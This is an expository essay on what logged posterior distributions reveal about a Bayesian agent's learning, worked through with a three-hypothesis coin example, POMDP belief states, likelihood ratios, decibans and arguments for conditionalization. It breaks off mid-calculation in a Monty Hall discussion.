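# Inspectability of Learning in Bayesian Agents: What Recorded Belief Distributions Reveal and Where They Mislead

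## Bayesian agents and the record of their beliefs

A Bayesian agent assigns a probability to each of several hypotheses about the world and revises those probabilities by Bayes' rule after each observation. The agent may be a person, a computer program or an idealised reasoner in a theory. Statisticians use the idea to draw conclusions from data, economists to model how people form expectations, and philosophers to describe rational belief. In every case, a single probability distribution contains what the agent has learned about its hypotheses, and an observer can record that distribution. If the observer does so after each of the agent's observations, is the agent's learning transparent?

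There is a good argument that it is, and the argument comes from control theory. It needs some vocabulary first.

### Bayes' rule

A hypothesis, for a Bayesian agent, has to be definite enough to give a probability to each observation that could come next. "This will be a wet year" is too loose, while "each day is wet with probability 0.4" will do. The agent's hypothesis space is the set of hypotheses to which it gives any probability at all. Its prior is its distribution over that set before an observation, and its posterior is its distribution afterwards. The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability which that hypothesis gives to the observation the agent actually made. Bayes' rule connects the three:

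$$P(h \mid x) = \frac{P(x \mid h)\,P(h)}{\sum_{h'} P(x \mid h')\,P(h')}$$

Here $h$ is a hypothesis, $x$ is the observation, $P(h)$ is the prior probability of $h$, $P(x \mid h)$ is its likelihood and $P(h \mid x)$ is its posterior probability. The sum in the denominator runs over every hypothesis $h'$ in the space. It is the marginal likelihood, the probability of $x$ averaged over all hypotheses, weighted by their prior probabilities. Since it is the same for every $h$, dividing by it makes the posterior probabilities add up to one without changing their ratios.

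*Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a survey of Bayesian methods for agents that learn by trial and error, describes Bayesian inference in four steps: choose a prior, choose a statistical model that links the unknown quantity to the data, observe the data, and compute the posterior. The prior and the model are both chosen before any data are observed.

A distribution is a prior or a posterior relative to a particular observation. The agent's posterior after Monday's observation is also its prior for Tuesday's. A belief log records the agent's starting prior, followed by its posterior at every step. It does not include the observations unless someone has added them.

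Beliefs about hypotheses also commit the agent to forecasts. Its predictive distribution gives a probability to each possible next observation $y$, averaged over the hypotheses by their current weight:

$$P(y) = \sum_{h} P(y \mid h)\,P(h)$$

This is the same sum as the denominator of Bayes' rule. Before the observation, the agent has a value of the sum for each possible outcome. The marginal likelihood is the value for the outcome the agent then observes.

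### A coin with three possible biases

For example, an agent might consider three hypotheses about a coin, that its chance of landing heads is 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8, and give each a prior probability of one third. Under each hypothesis the flips are independent, so earlier results do not change the chance of heads on the next flip.

The coin lands heads. The likelihoods are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and the marginal likelihood is a third of their sum, which is 0.5. Bayes' rule then gives

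$$\frac{0.2 \times \tfrac{1}{3}}{0.5} = 0.133, \qquad \frac{0.5 \times \tfrac{1}{3}}{0.5} = 0.333, \qquad \frac{0.8 \times \tfrac{1}{3}}{0.5} = 0.533.$$

The predictive probability of heads on the next flip is 0.133 × 0.2 + 0.333 × 0.5 + 0.533 × 0.8 = 0.62, up from 0.5 before the first flip. The agent would use this weighted average to price a bet, even though the chance of heads is not 0.62 under any of the three hypotheses.

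If the coin lands heads again and then tails, the agent's beliefs run as follows.

| Flips so far | Chance is 0.2 | Chance is 0.5 | Chance is 0.8 | Predictive probability of heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.500 |
| heads | 0.133 | 0.333 | 0.533 | 0.620 |
| heads, heads | 0.043 | 0.269 | 0.688 | 0.694 |
| heads, heads, tails | 0.112 | 0.439 | 0.449 | 0.601 |

The belief log proper consists of the three middle columns.

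### The belief state

The coin agent only watches. Many agents also act, and a theorem about acting supplies the main reason to think the log complete.

The theorem concerns partially observable Markov decision processes, or POMDPs. In a POMDP, the agent cannot see the state of the world. At each step it takes an action, which earns a reward and may change the state, and then receives an observation that depends, perhaps unreliably, on the new state. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) gives the example of a robot in a large office building. Its movements sometimes fail, and it sometimes mistakes a corridor for a corner. The robot cannot be sure where it is, but it can assign a probability to each place. This distribution is its belief state, the posterior over the hidden states given everything the robot has done and observed.

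When the agent takes action $a$ and observes $o$, the belief state $b$ changes to $b'$ by the formula

$$b'(s') = \frac{O(s', a, o)\sum_{s} T(s, a, s')\,b(s)}{P(o \mid a, b)}$$

where $T(s, a, s')$ is the chance that the action takes the world from state $s$ to state $s'$, and $O(s', a, o)$ is the chance of observing $o$ on arrival in $s'$. The sum works out where the world has probably gone. The rest is Bayes' rule, with $O$ as the likelihood and the marginal likelihood underneath.

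In a small example from Kaelbling and colleagues, four cells lie in a row, with a goal in the third, and the other three look identical. The agent can move east or west. A move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes the opposite way, and an agent that runs into the end of the row stays where it is. At the start, the agent assigns probability one third to each of cells 1, 2 and 4. It moves east and does not see the goal. The movement probabilities alone would put 0.067 on cell 1, 0.3 on cell 2, 0.333 on cell 3 and 0.3 on cell 4. Not seeing the goal rules out cell 3, and rescaling the rest gives 0.1, 0.45, 0 and 0.45. After the agent moves east again and still does not see the goal, its belief state is 0.1, 0.164, 0 and 0.736. It is now fairly confident that it started in cell 4 and has stayed there because it was moving into the eastern wall.

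Once the agent has those four numbers, it can discard the history that produced them. Åström (1965), in *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I*, showed that the distribution over hidden states is a sufficient statistic for the whole history of actions and observations, meaning it keeps everything in the history that bears on the hidden state. In practice, according to Kaelbling and colleagues, no further facts about the agent's past could raise its expected reward. Sources credit the result to different people. *VJEPA* (2026), a paper on predictive models of the world, credits Åström with the original demonstration. Sawaki and Ichikawa (1978) credit Dynkin, and Monahan (1982), in *A Survey of Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, credits Striebel with a proof for a wide class of control problems.

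Sinha and Mahajan (2024), in *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs*, give two conditions under which an agent loses nothing by relying on a summary of its past. For each action, the summary must determine the expected immediate reward and the probabilities of what the summary will be one step later. The belief state meets both conditions. The expected reward of an action is its reward in each state, averaged by the probability of that state. The belief and the action also determine the probability of each next observation, and the formula above turns each observation into a next belief. In a task with a fixed number of steps, the best action on the last step therefore depends only on the belief. On the step before, the best action depends on the expected immediate reward and the value of the beliefs it might lead to, and the current belief determines the probability of each. The same argument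 applies to every earlier step.

*Finite Memory Belief Approximation for Optimal Control* (2026) states that any two histories ending in the same belief give the same probabilities for future states, observations and costs, whatever the agent does next. This is convenient for choosing actions, but it also means that a belief may not show which of two histories led to it.

The theorem requires the whole distribution. Kaelbling and colleagues consider keeping only the most probable state but reject the idea, because a lost robot may do best to ask for directions, and its most probable location does not show that it is lost. In the coin example, suppose the agent may pay 0.65 for a ticket worth 1 if the next flip lands heads. After one head, its predictive probability of heads is 0.62, so it should refuse. After two heads, the probability is 0.694, so it should buy. The most probable hypothesis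 is a heads probability of 0.8 both times, so a log of only that hypothesis would show no change even though the right decision reverses. Sinha and Mahajan point out that a window of the most recent observations is not enough in general either.

The result about a robot's position also applies to hypotheses, because a fixed unknown, such as the bias of the coin, is a hidden state that never changes. The sum over transitions then reduces to a single term, and the formula for $b'$ becomes Bayes' rule as given above. *Experimentation Platforms Meet Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a paper on the continuous monitoring of experiments, treats an unknown parameter this way. It includes the posterior over the parameter in the state on which the decision depends, which turns a problem with an unknown quantity into an ordinary decision process.

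All of this assumes a correct model. Kaelbling and colleagues seek the best behaviour given a complete and correct model of the world's dynamics, and Monahan notes that in a POMDP the current state is the only thing the decision maker does not know. Sinha and Mahajan regard the need for a model as a serious limitation, since an agent without a model of the dynamics cannot compute a belief state. The agent can treat uncertain dynamics as another hidden quantity, like the coin's bias, but then its hypothesis space must include the true dynamics, and it must have the right likelihoods for every candidate. It can do the same calculations with a false model, but the theorem no longer guarantees the result.

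The theorem shows that there is an optimal policy that uses only the belief state, but it does not guarantee that a particular agent acts on the beliefs in its log. *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games* (2026) tested language-model players whose beliefs were explicitly recorded outside the model. The good side's win rate was 0.390 when the beliefs were active and 0.205 otherwise, but the measured consistency between the players' actions and the recorded beliefs was only about 0.21. The paper does not establish why the win rate rose.

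### Four things to ask of a belief log

People who audit artificial agents already argue for belief logs. In *Model Validation of Agentic AI Systems*, Dixon (2026) gives the sufficiency theorem as the main reason to check an agent's beliefs. If the best decisions depend on the past only through beliefs, then the quality of those beliefs is one of the main things to examine. Dixon divides an agent's work into observations, beliefs, forecasts, actions and utility so that an auditor can tell a failure of inference from a failure of decision.

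Examining an agent's beliefs separately from its actions can change a diagnosis. *Distilling Bayesian Belief States into Language Models for Auditable Negotiation* (2026) examines a program that bargains while keeping a posterior over the six possible orderings of its opponent's priorities. In one dialogue, the program ranked the correct ordering first but rejected an offer that a planner would have accepted under either the program's posterior or the correct one. In another, it ranked a wrong ordering first but accepted an offer that was worth accepting. The action alone looks good, but the log shows an error that could have lost it the deal, because a planner using the program's posterior would have rejected the offer.

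*Position* (2026) argues for explicit belief states in systems of AI agents. One objection it lists is that a probabilistic belief state may make a system harder to interpret. Whether it does depends largely on what the person reading the log hopes to find out.

An accurate log of the coin agent's beliefs can be useful for answering one question about the agent and of little use for another. One observer may want to know what the agent believes, that is, how probable it considers each bias and what it expects of the next flip. Another may want to know why its beliefs changed between one row and the next, which depends on what it saw and how that evidence bore on the three hypotheses. Someone about to bet alongside the agent wants to know whether it is right, and will care more about the coin than about the log. A sceptic may ask whether the agent used Bayes' rule at all, or whether some other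 procedure produced the rows.

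## What each recorded update shows and what it leaves out

Someone who never saw the coin can still learn a good deal about why the coin agent's beliefs changed by comparing the hypotheses in pairs across two neighbouring rows of its log.

### Likelihood ratios from successive entries

The odds of one hypothesis against another are the ratio of their probabilities. To find out how an observation changes the odds, write Bayes' rule once for hypothesis $h_i$ and once for hypothesis $h_j$, and divide the first equation by the second. Both have the same marginal likelihood in the denominator, so it cancels:

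$$\frac{P(h_i \mid x)}{P(h_j \mid x)} = \frac{P(x \mid h_i)}{P(x \mid h_j)} \times \frac{P(h_i)}{P(h_j)}$$

This is the odds form of Bayes' rule. The factor in the middle is the likelihood ratio, which measures how far the observation favours $h_i$ over $h_j$. *An Axiomatic Framework for Belief Updates* (2013) points out that the prior odds and the likelihood ratio are enough to determine the posterior odds.

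An observer with a belief log can use the equation in the other direction. The log contains the odds before and after each observation, and dividing one by the other gives the likelihood ratio. If $b_t(h)$ is the probability of $h$ after $t$ observations, then

$$\frac{P(x_t \mid h_i)}{P(x_t \mid h_j)} = \frac{b_t(h_i)\,/\,b_t(h_j)}{b_{t-1}(h_i)\,/\,b_{t-1}(h_j)}$$

where each likelihood takes account of any earlier observations that matter to the hypothesis. The observation $x_t$ appears only on the left, so the observer does not need to know what it was.

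The coin agent starts with odds of 1:1 between a heads probability of 0.8 and one of 0.2. After the first flip, the logged probabilities of these hypotheses are 0.533 and 0.133, so the odds are 4:1. Whatever the agent saw was therefore four times as probable under 0.8 as under 0.2. The same two rows give a ratio of 2.5 for 0.5 over 0.2, and 1.6 for 0.8 over 0.5. The odds of 0.8 against 0.2 rise to 16:1 after the second flip, another factor of 4, and return to 4:1 after the third, a factor of ¼. Anyone who knows the three hypotheses can conclude that the coin landed heads, heads, tails.

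Following a single column of the log can mislead. The probability of a fair coin stays at 0.333 after the first head and drops to 0.269 after the second, although the agent saw the same thing both times. In *Deconstructing Bayesian Inference*, the blogger danabo (2021) writes the update of a single hypothesis as multiplication by its likelihood divided by the marginal likelihood. The fair coin's likelihood is 0.5 on both flips, but the marginal likelihood rises from 0.5 to 0.62 because the first head shifted the agent's belief towards 0.8. The odds of 0.5 against 0.2 don't depend on the marginal likelihood, so they grow by a factor of 2.5 each time.

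The philosopher Richard Jeffrey once mistakenly used the ratio of new to old probability to represent what an agent learns from new evidence. He wanted to be able to apply the same lesson to a different prior, but Wagner's (2022) *Postscript to Richard Jeffrey's Conditioning, Kinematics, and Exchangeability* shows that doing so can produce "probabilities" that add up to more than one. For example, a ratio of 2 makes sense only for a hypothesis whose prior is at most one half. The ratio of new to old odds has no such restriction. It captures what the new evidence contributed, whereas a posterior reflects all the evidence so far.

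### Weight of evidence

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

$$\log(\text{posterior odds}) = \log(\text{prior odds}) + \log(\text{likelihood ratio})$$

The last term is the weight of evidence. Alan Turing used it for codebreaking during the Second World War, and the statistician I. J. Good, his main statistical assistant in 1941, later made it widely known. *A. M. Turing's Statistical Work in World War II* (Good, 1979) credits Turing as the first to see the value of naming its units. With logarithms to base 10, the unit is a ban, named after Banbury, the town where the codebreakers' score sheets were printed. A tenth of a ban is a deciban, which multiplies the odds by about 5/4. The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce had used the term "weight of evidence" in 1878, and Bayesian Spectacles' *Did Alan Turing Invent the Bayes factor?* notes that statisticians had published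 articles promoting such ratios before Turing used them.

Turing (2015), in *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography*, a wartime paper kept secret for decades, gives an example with invented statistics. One man in five dies of heart failure, so the prior odds that a particular man did are 1:4, or −6 decibans. He died in bed, which is true of 2/3 of men who die of heart failure and 1/4 of the others, and this adds 4.3 decibans. His father died of heart failure (2/5 against 1/6), which adds 3.8, and his bedroom was on the ground floor (1/2 against 1/20), which adds 10. The total is 12.1 decibans, or odds of about 16:1. The sum is correct only if the three facts are independent both among men who die of heart failure and among men who do not, and Turing states this assumption.

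For the coin agent, each head adds 6 decibans of evidence for 0.8 over 0.2, and each tail subtracts 6. Two heads and a tail give a total of 6 decibans, which is the 4:1 ratio in the final row.

Recording log-odds also avoids some problems with recording probabilities. In *Weight of Evidence*, Good objects to measuring support by the difference between the new probability and the old. A rise from 1/2 to 3/4 and a rise from 3/4 to 1 are both gains of 1/4, but the second makes the hypothesis certain. Rounding is another problem when probabilities are close to 0 or 1. If the coin lands heads six times in a row, the probability of the 0.2 hypothesis falls to about 0.0002. A log with three decimal places would show 0.000, and an observer could no longer calculate how later flips affected that hypothesis. A log of the odds in decibans would show −36 for 0.2 against 0.8, and could still record the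 effect of every later flip.

Better precision does not help when a hypothesis has a probability of exactly zero. The probability stays at zero whatever the agent observes, so the log does not show whether later observations supported the hypothesis or counted against it.

### Different observations, identical updates

Two successive recorded belief distributions show the likelihood ratios of the observation between them and nothing else about it. *Euclidean Properties of Bayesian Updating* (Chauvin, 2021) describes a one-to-one correspondence between Bayesian updates and lists of log-likelihood ratios, with one ratio for each hypothesis measured against a fixed reference. Two observations with the same list therefore produce the same update, even if they differ in other ways.

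Suppose the coin sometimes rolls off the table, and every hypothesis gives this a probability of 0.1 regardless of which side comes up. Heads on the floor then has likelihoods of 0.02, 0.05 and 0.08. These are in the same ratio as the likelihoods for heads in general, so the posterior is the same. Likewise, if two successive rows are identical, the agent may have seen nothing, or something that every hypothesis made equally probable.

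Some sequences of observations also cancel out, depending on the hypothesis space. Chauvin compares two agents who watch a coin. One considers only two hypotheses, a bias towards heads and an equal bias towards tails. Only the surplus of heads over tails affects its beliefs, so it holds the same beliefs after two heads and one tail as after three heads and two tails. The other agent considers every possible bias, and its beliefs depend on both counts. The beliefs of the coin agent with three hypotheses also depend on both counts. A head and a tail together leave the odds between 0.2 and 0.8 unchanged but raise the probability of the fair coin from 0.333 to 0.439. Given the starting prior and the hypotheses, an observer could work out from the final posterior how many heads and tails the agent saw.

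The order is another matter. For heads, heads, tails, the likelihoods of the whole sequence are

$$0.2^2 \times 0.8 = 0.032, \qquad 0.5^3 = 0.125, \qquad 0.8^2 \times 0.2 = 0.128.$$

Changing the order of the factors does not change the products, so heads, tails, heads and tails, heads, heads lead to the same final posterior of 0.112, 0.439 and 0.449. The posteriors along the way differ:

| Flips | After the first flip | After the second flip | After the third flip |
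|---|---|---|---|
| heads, heads, tails | 0.133, 0.333, 0.533 | 0.043, 0.269, 0.688 | 0.112, 0.439, 0.449 |
| heads, tails, heads | 0.133, 0.333, 0.533 | 0.281, 0.439, 0.281 | 0.112, 0.439, 0.449 |
| tails, heads, heads | 0.533, 0.333, 0.133 | 0.281, 0.439, 0.281 | 0.112, 0.439, 0.449 |

A step-by-step log therefore restores the order in this case, because heads and tails have different likelihood ratios.

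Under some hypotheses, the order of events matters. If the agent also considered the hypothesis that the coin tends to repeat its last result, then heads, heads, tails would have a different likelihood from heads, tails, heads. But the order in which the agent learns the results doesn't affect its final beliefs. It could read the same three numbered results from last to first and end up with the same beliefs. Good even suggests, as an aid to judgment, imagining that the evidence had arrived in some other order.

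None of this conflicts with the sufficiency theorem. Good defines a summary of the evidence as sufficient if it carries the same weight of evidence as the original for every pair of hypotheses. For the coin agent, "two heads and a tail" is a sufficient summary of the three flips. The agent loses nothing by forgetting the order, since the order has no bearing on its hypotheses.

### Why absolute fit disappears

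The likelihood ratio compares hypotheses with one another, and a log of posteriors may look equally impressive when all of them predicted badly. To prove this, multiply every likelihood by the same positive constant $c$. Bayes' rule becomes

$$\frac{c\,P(x \mid h)\,P(h)}{\sum_{h'} c\,P(x \mid h')\,P(h')} = \frac{c\,P(x \mid h)\,P(h)}{c\sum_{h'} P(x \mid h')\,P(h')} = \frac{P(x \mid h)\,P(h)}{\sum_{h'} P(x \mid h')\,P(h')}$$

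The constant factors out of the sum and cancels, so the posterior is unchanged. This holds for any positive $c$ that keeps the likelihoods between 0 and 1, even one in a million.

Suppose the coin agent's three hypotheses also allow the coin to land on its edge, with probabilities of 0.0002, 0.0005 and 0.0008, and each hypothesis's probability of tails is reduced by the same amount. If the first flip lands on edge, the likelihoods are a thousandth of those for heads, so their ratios are the same and the posterior is again 0.133, 0.333 and 0.533. The agent expected heads on half of flips and an edge landing on one in 2,000, but the log records the same row for either result. An observer can see which hypothesis predicted the flip best, but can't tell from the row whether any hypothesis gave it a high probability.

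D'Agostini (2010) notes in *A defense of Columbo*, an introduction to probabilistic reasoning, that adding a new hypothesis to the space changes the absolute probabilities of the old ones but not their odds against each other. A posterior of 0.99 may therefore mean only that the alternatives in the space were poor.

Each update loses exactly one number. If the agent also records the marginal likelihood, an observer can recover every individual likelihood by rearranging Bayes' rule:

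$$P(x \mid h) = P(x)\,\frac{P(h \mid x)}{P(h)}$$

On the first flip of the original coin, this gives 0.5 × 0.533 / 0.333 = 0.8 for the hypothesis that favours heads. It would be easy to add to most logs.

Background knowledge can sometimes supply the missing number. The likelihoods of heads under the three hypotheses are in the proportions 2:5:8, and those of tails are in the proportions 8:5:2. If the observer knows that heads and tails are the only outcomes and that the hypotheses do not change between flips, the two probabilities must add up to one under each hypothesis, so the probabilities of heads must be 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. The observer will rarely have a complete list of outcomes for an agent that reads newspaper articles or medical scans. Finding out whether any hypothesis fits generally requires checking the model against the observations themselves.

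### What was never in the log

Even a complete set of likelihoods would not explain why the agent chose them. D'Agostini discusses a television episode in which the detective Columbo gets a murdered woman's husband, a photographer, to pick from a shelf of cameras the one used to photograph her. A *New Scientist* article dismissed this as weak evidence, since anyone had a 1 in 12 chance of picking that camera at random. D'Agostini, who counts thirteen cameras, accepts that a random choice would give a likelihood ratio of only 13, but regards the scene as practically conclusive because the circumstances in which a fact comes to light affect its likelihood. If each side logged the observation, the logs would record the same choice of camera but very different updates, with no explanation for the difference.

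This affects what an outsider should do with a likelihood ratio from someone else's log. Forensic scientists often recommend that an expert report a likelihood ratio and the court multiply its own prior odds by it. Lund and Iyer (2022), in *Bayesian Reasoning and Evidence Communication*, argue that this departs from Bayesian reasoning, because Bayes' rule connects one person's prior odds, likelihood ratio and posterior odds, and the laws of probability do not dictate which priors or likelihoods to use. They think the court should treat the expert's number as new evidence and ask how likely the expert would have been to arrive at it under each hypothesis. The distinction makes little difference for the coin agent, because a hypothesis that the chance of heads is 0.8 already specifies the likelihood, but it matters a great deal when the likelihood is a judgment, such as how often two people's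 handwriting looks alike.

A recorded update also leaves out where the prior came from. Turing considers three messages in a new cipher, all with the same two letters in the 17th and 18th places, and asks whether this is a rule of the cipher. He puts the prior probability of such a rule at about 1 in 5,000,000 by multiplying 1/500 (a "complete guess" that there is a rule of this type), 1/15 (another guess, for the position) and 1/676 (for the particular pair of letters). The three messages then make the odds about 60:1 in favour of the rule. If the first guess had been 1/5,000, the odds would have been about 6:1. Turing remarks that codebreakers usually state the 1 in 5,000,000 figure without explanation, and someone who saw only that figure would not know which part of it to question. He also calls the calculation somewhat fallacious, because it considers only a fixed rule and pure chance,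 and other theories are always possible.

A prior may also contain data that no longer appear anywhere else. *Publishing statistical models* (Cranmer, Kraml and colleagues, 2021) describes how particle physicists who use Bayesian methods often build calibration measurements into the prior, which then stands in for them. If two agents start from priors based on the same calibration data, an observer who combines their conclusions as though they were independent will count those data twice.

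Published analyses often omit such details. *Bayesian Analysis Reporting Guidelines* (Kruschke, 2021) cites a survey of 99 applied Bayesian articles, 55.6% of which did not report the prior's settings. *Uptake of Bayesian robust information borrowing in Phase II clinical trials* (Weru, Calderazzo and colleagues, 2026) reviews mid-stage drug trials that used Bayesian methods to add data. Of the 23 that took data from outside the trial, five did not cite the source. Of the 12 that gave the borrowed data a fixed, reduced weight, only four explained how they chose it.

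Finally, an agent's actions depend on its utilities, the values it places on outcomes, as well as on its beliefs. After two heads, a coin agent that maximises its expected winnings should pay 0.65 for the ticket on heads. An agent with the same belief log that weighs losses twice as heavily as equal gains should refuse, because its expected gain is 0.694 × 0.35 = 0.243 and its weighted expected loss is 2 × 0.306 × 0.65 = 0.398. Kruschke therefore asks researchers who base a decision on a posterior to report the loss function, which specifies how bad each kind of error would be.

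### What to record

Particle physicists have long debated how much of an analysis to publish. Cranmer and colleagues recommend releasing the observed data and the full statistical model, which gives the probability of any possible data under each setting of the parameters. Other researchers can then reproduce the original posteriors. They can also simulate new data, which they could not do with only the likelihood function for the observed data. The practice is spreading. According to *Reinterpretation and preservation of data and analyses in HEP* (2025), the ATLAS collaboration at CERN released its first full models of a widely used type in 2019, and the CMS collaboration has since published the model behind its 2012 observation of the Higgs boson.

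Recording a Bayesian agent's likelihoods lets an observer check its updates directly. Suppose the log shows that the odds of the 0.8 hypothesis against the 0.2 hypothesis triple after every head. An observer who has the observations but not the likelihoods cannot tell whether the agent's likelihoods are in the ratio 3:1 or the agent is updating incorrectly. If the log also records likelihoods of 0.8 and 0.2, the observer can see the error, because the odds should have quadrupled. Without recorded likelihoods, an observer has to rely on indirect tests of whether the agent follows Bayes' rule.

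The table compares four records, each of which includes the starting prior. In the first three rows, we assume that the agent used Bayes' rule. Only the last record lets an observer recompute every update.

| Record | What an observer can reconstruct | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Final posterior | Current odds between hypotheses, and the total weight of evidence since the start | The individual updates and their order |
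| Posterior at each step | The likelihood ratio of each observation, for every pair of hypotheses with positive probability | What the agent observed, and how well any hypothesis predicted it |
| Posteriors and observations | Which observation led to which change, and whether repeated observations had the same effect | The likelihoods, and so an independent check of each update |
| Posteriors, observations and likelihoods | Every update, and the marginal likelihood of each observation | Reasons for the likelihoods, the source of the prior, and the agent's utilities |

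## When Bayes' rule correctly describes how an agent reasons

An observer can recover likelihood ratios from a belief log only if the agent used Bayes' rule to get from each row to the next. Mathematically, the rule relates probabilities that the agent holds at one moment, including its probability for a hypothesis given a possible observation. Using the rule for learning adds the claim that, when the observation occurs, the agent should adopt that conditional probability as its new probability for the hypothesis.

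$$P_{\text{new}}(h) = P_{\text{old}}(h \mid x)$$

Philosophers call this conditionalization. Hacking (1967), in *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability*, pointed out that the axioms of probability do not require it. Before the first flip, the coin agent gives the hypothesis that favours heads a probability of 0.533 conditional on heads. If it then sees heads and leaves all three hypotheses at one third, its old and new probabilities both obey the axioms. The axioms apply to each row of a log separately, so shuffling the rows would not violate them.

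### Two arguments for conditionalization

The older argument uses a Dutch book, a set of bets that together lose money whatever happens. David Lewis devised a version in which the bets are spread over time, and Paul Teller published it in 1973. *Supplement to Bayesian Epistemology* (Talbott, 2008) gives an example. An agent assigns probability 0.2 to $E$ and 0.5 to $S$ given $E$, but plans to raise its probability for $S$ to 0.6 if it learns $E$. A bookmaker who knows the plan can make a Dutch book from three bets, each of which the agent considers fair when it accepts.

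| Bet | $E$ is false | $E$ and $S$ are true | $E$ is true, $S$ is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent pays 0.02 for a ticket worth 0.10 if $E$ is true | −0.02 | +0.08 | +0.08 |
| The agent sells, for 0.50, a ticket worth 1 if $S$ is true; the sale is void if $E$ is false | 0 | −0.50 | +0.50 |
| After learning $E$, the agent pays 0.60 for a ticket worth 1 if $S$ is true | 0 | +0.40 | −0.60 |
| Total | −0.02 | −0.02 | −0.02 |

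If the agent planned to lower its probability to 0.4, the bookmaker would swap the agent's side in the second and third bets and make the same profit.

The argument assumes that the agent will take either side of any bet at the price its probabilities make fair. It also assumes that the agent has settled in advance how it will respond to $E$, because the bookmaker needs the planned figure of 0.6 to set up the first two bets. The bookmaker cannot trap an agent that changes its mind unpredictably in this way. In *Against Conditionalization*, Bacchus, Kyburg and Thalos (1990) deny that such arguments show that rationality requires conditionalization. An agent that can do elementary logic will notice that a package of bets is sure to lose and can refuse it, whatever the agent's probabilities are.

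The argument may also prove too much, because a Dutch book of the same kind supports the Reflection Principle. According to this principle, your current probability for a claim, on the supposition that you will later give it probability $p$, should be $p$. *Diachronic Dutch book arguments* notes that Reflection has numerous compelling counterexamples. For instance, a woman who expects to be drunk at midnight, and certain then that she can drive safely, should not be certain of it now. Maher (1992), in *Diachronic Rationality*, calls the betting argument for Reflection fallacious. He nevertheless thinks that, under suitable conditions, it is irrational to carry out a change of belief that violates Reflection, and he treats conditionalization as a special case of that principle.

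The other main argument does not involve money. In *Justifying conditionalisation*, Greaves and Wallace (2006) ask which updating rule an agent should expect to lead to the best beliefs. They assign each belief distribution an epistemic utility that depends on the distribution and the actual state of the world, and prove that, under certain conditions, conditionalization is the only rule that maximizes expected epistemic utility.

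One common measure of inaccuracy adds up the squared differences between an agent's probabilities and the truth, counting the true hypothesis as 1 and the others as 0. Before the first flip, the coin agent can use its prior to calculate the expected inaccuracy of any plan for responding to the flip. The expected inaccuracy is 0.667 if it plans to ignore the flip and 0.587 if it plans to conditionalize. If it plans to overreact, moving its probabilities to 0, 1/3 and 2/3 after a head and to 2/3, 1/3 and 0 after a tail, the expected inaccuracy is 0.622.

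The proof uses a measure under which an agent with any given distribution assigns that distribution a lower expected penalty than any other. The part of the prior in which the coin lands heads, rescaled to add up to one, is the prior conditional on heads, so the best distribution to hold after heads is the conditional one. The same is true for tails. A plan's expected penalty is the average of its penalties after heads and after tails, so the best plan is to conditionalize in both cases. *An Accuracy-Dominance Argument for Conditionalization* (2018) defends the rule without taking expectations, by arguing that if an agent's plan is not to conditionalize its prior, some other pair of prior and plan is more accurate overall however the world turns out.

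The agent in Greaves and Wallace's argument must care about accuracy, measure it in a suitable way, and judge its plans by its own prior. Conditionalization is the best plan judged by that prior, even if the prior is foolish. In the simplest forms of the betting and accuracy arguments, the agent also knows that it will learn exactly one proposition from a list of mutually exclusive ones. Many agents don't meet these conditions, and their logs have to be interpreted differently.

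### Evidence that is less than certain

Suppose the coin lands in a dim corner, and after a glance the agent considers heads 70% likely. It has not learned for certain how the coin landed. It could in principle conditionalize on an exact description of what it saw, but it would need the likelihood of that visual experience under each hypothesis, which few agents have.

Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule for such cases. The agent works out what it would believe if it were certain of heads and what it would believe if it were certain of tails, and averages the two:

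$$P_{\text{new}}(h) = 0.7\,P_{\text{old}}(h \mid \text{heads}) + 0.3\,P_{\text{old}}(h \mid \text{tails})$$

If each hypothesis starts at one third, the one that favours heads rises to 0.7 × 0.533 + 0.3 × 0.133 = 0.413, the fair-coin hypothesis stays at 0.333, and the one that favours tails falls to 0.253. With 1 and 0 in place of 0.7 and 0.3, the rule becomes ordinary conditionalization.

The odds of 0.8 against 0.2 are now 1.63:1. An observer who assumes that the agent saw the flip clearly can't explain these odds, because a head would have multiplied them by 4 and a tail by ¼. Adding a column for 0.7, the agent's probability of heads after the glance, would explain this row, but that probability also depends on what the agent expected beforehand. The agent expected heads with probability 0.5, so the glance multiplied the odds of heads by 7/3. Had it expected heads with probability 0.62,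 as it does after one clear head, the same glance would have raised that probability to 0.79. It is therefore better to record the factor of 7/3, for the same reason that odds ratios were preferable to probability ratios in Wagner's treatment of Jeffrey.

Jeffrey's rule leaves the agent's beliefs conditional on heads, and those conditional on tails, unchanged. Grünwald and Halpern, in *Updating Probabilities*, work out when this is right. The chance of getting that particular glimpse must be the same in every situation where the coin shows heads, and the same in every situation where it shows tails. If coins weighted towards heads are shinier, and so easier to make out in poor light, a clear glimpse is evidence about the weighting as well as about the side that landed up, and Jeffrey's rule would miss this extra evidence.

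Some information does not fit even Jeffrey's format. In the Judy Benjamin problem, which Grünwald and Halpern take from Bas van Fraassen, a soldier is lost in a region divided into Red and Blue territory, each with a headquarters area and a second area. She gives each of the four areas a probability of ¼. She then learns by radio that *if* she is in Red territory, the odds are 3:1 that she is in its headquarters area. One popular method is to adopt the distribution that satisfies the message and has the smallest KL divergence from her old beliefs. This raises her probability of being in Blue territory from 0.5 to about 0.533, although the message seems irrelevant to which territory she is in.

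The method raises her probability for Blue whatever odds she hears, except odds of 1:1, which leave it unchanged. A conditionalizing agent could not expect its probability to rise in this way, because its present probability is the average of the probabilities it expects to have later. Grünwald and Halpern credit Seidenfeld with proving that no richer model of the situation would make this answer the result of conditioning. An observer therefore cannot explain the log of such an agent by supposing that it conditionalized on unrecorded evidence.

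### How the agent came to be told

People can reach a wrong answer by conditionalizing on something true, as the Monty Hall puzzle shows. A car is behind one of three doors and goats are behind the others. You pick door 1. The host, who knows where the car is, opens door 3 to reveal a goat and offers to let you switch to door 2. If you conditionalize on the proposition that the car is not behind door 3, doors 1 and 2 each get a probability of ½, and you wrongly conclude that there is no reason to switch.

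This ignores how the host chose a door. He always opens one that you did not pick and that hides a goat. If the car is behind door 2, he has to open door 3. If it is behind door 1, he has a choice, and we can let $q$ be the probability that he chooses door 3. The probability that the car is behind door 1 is then

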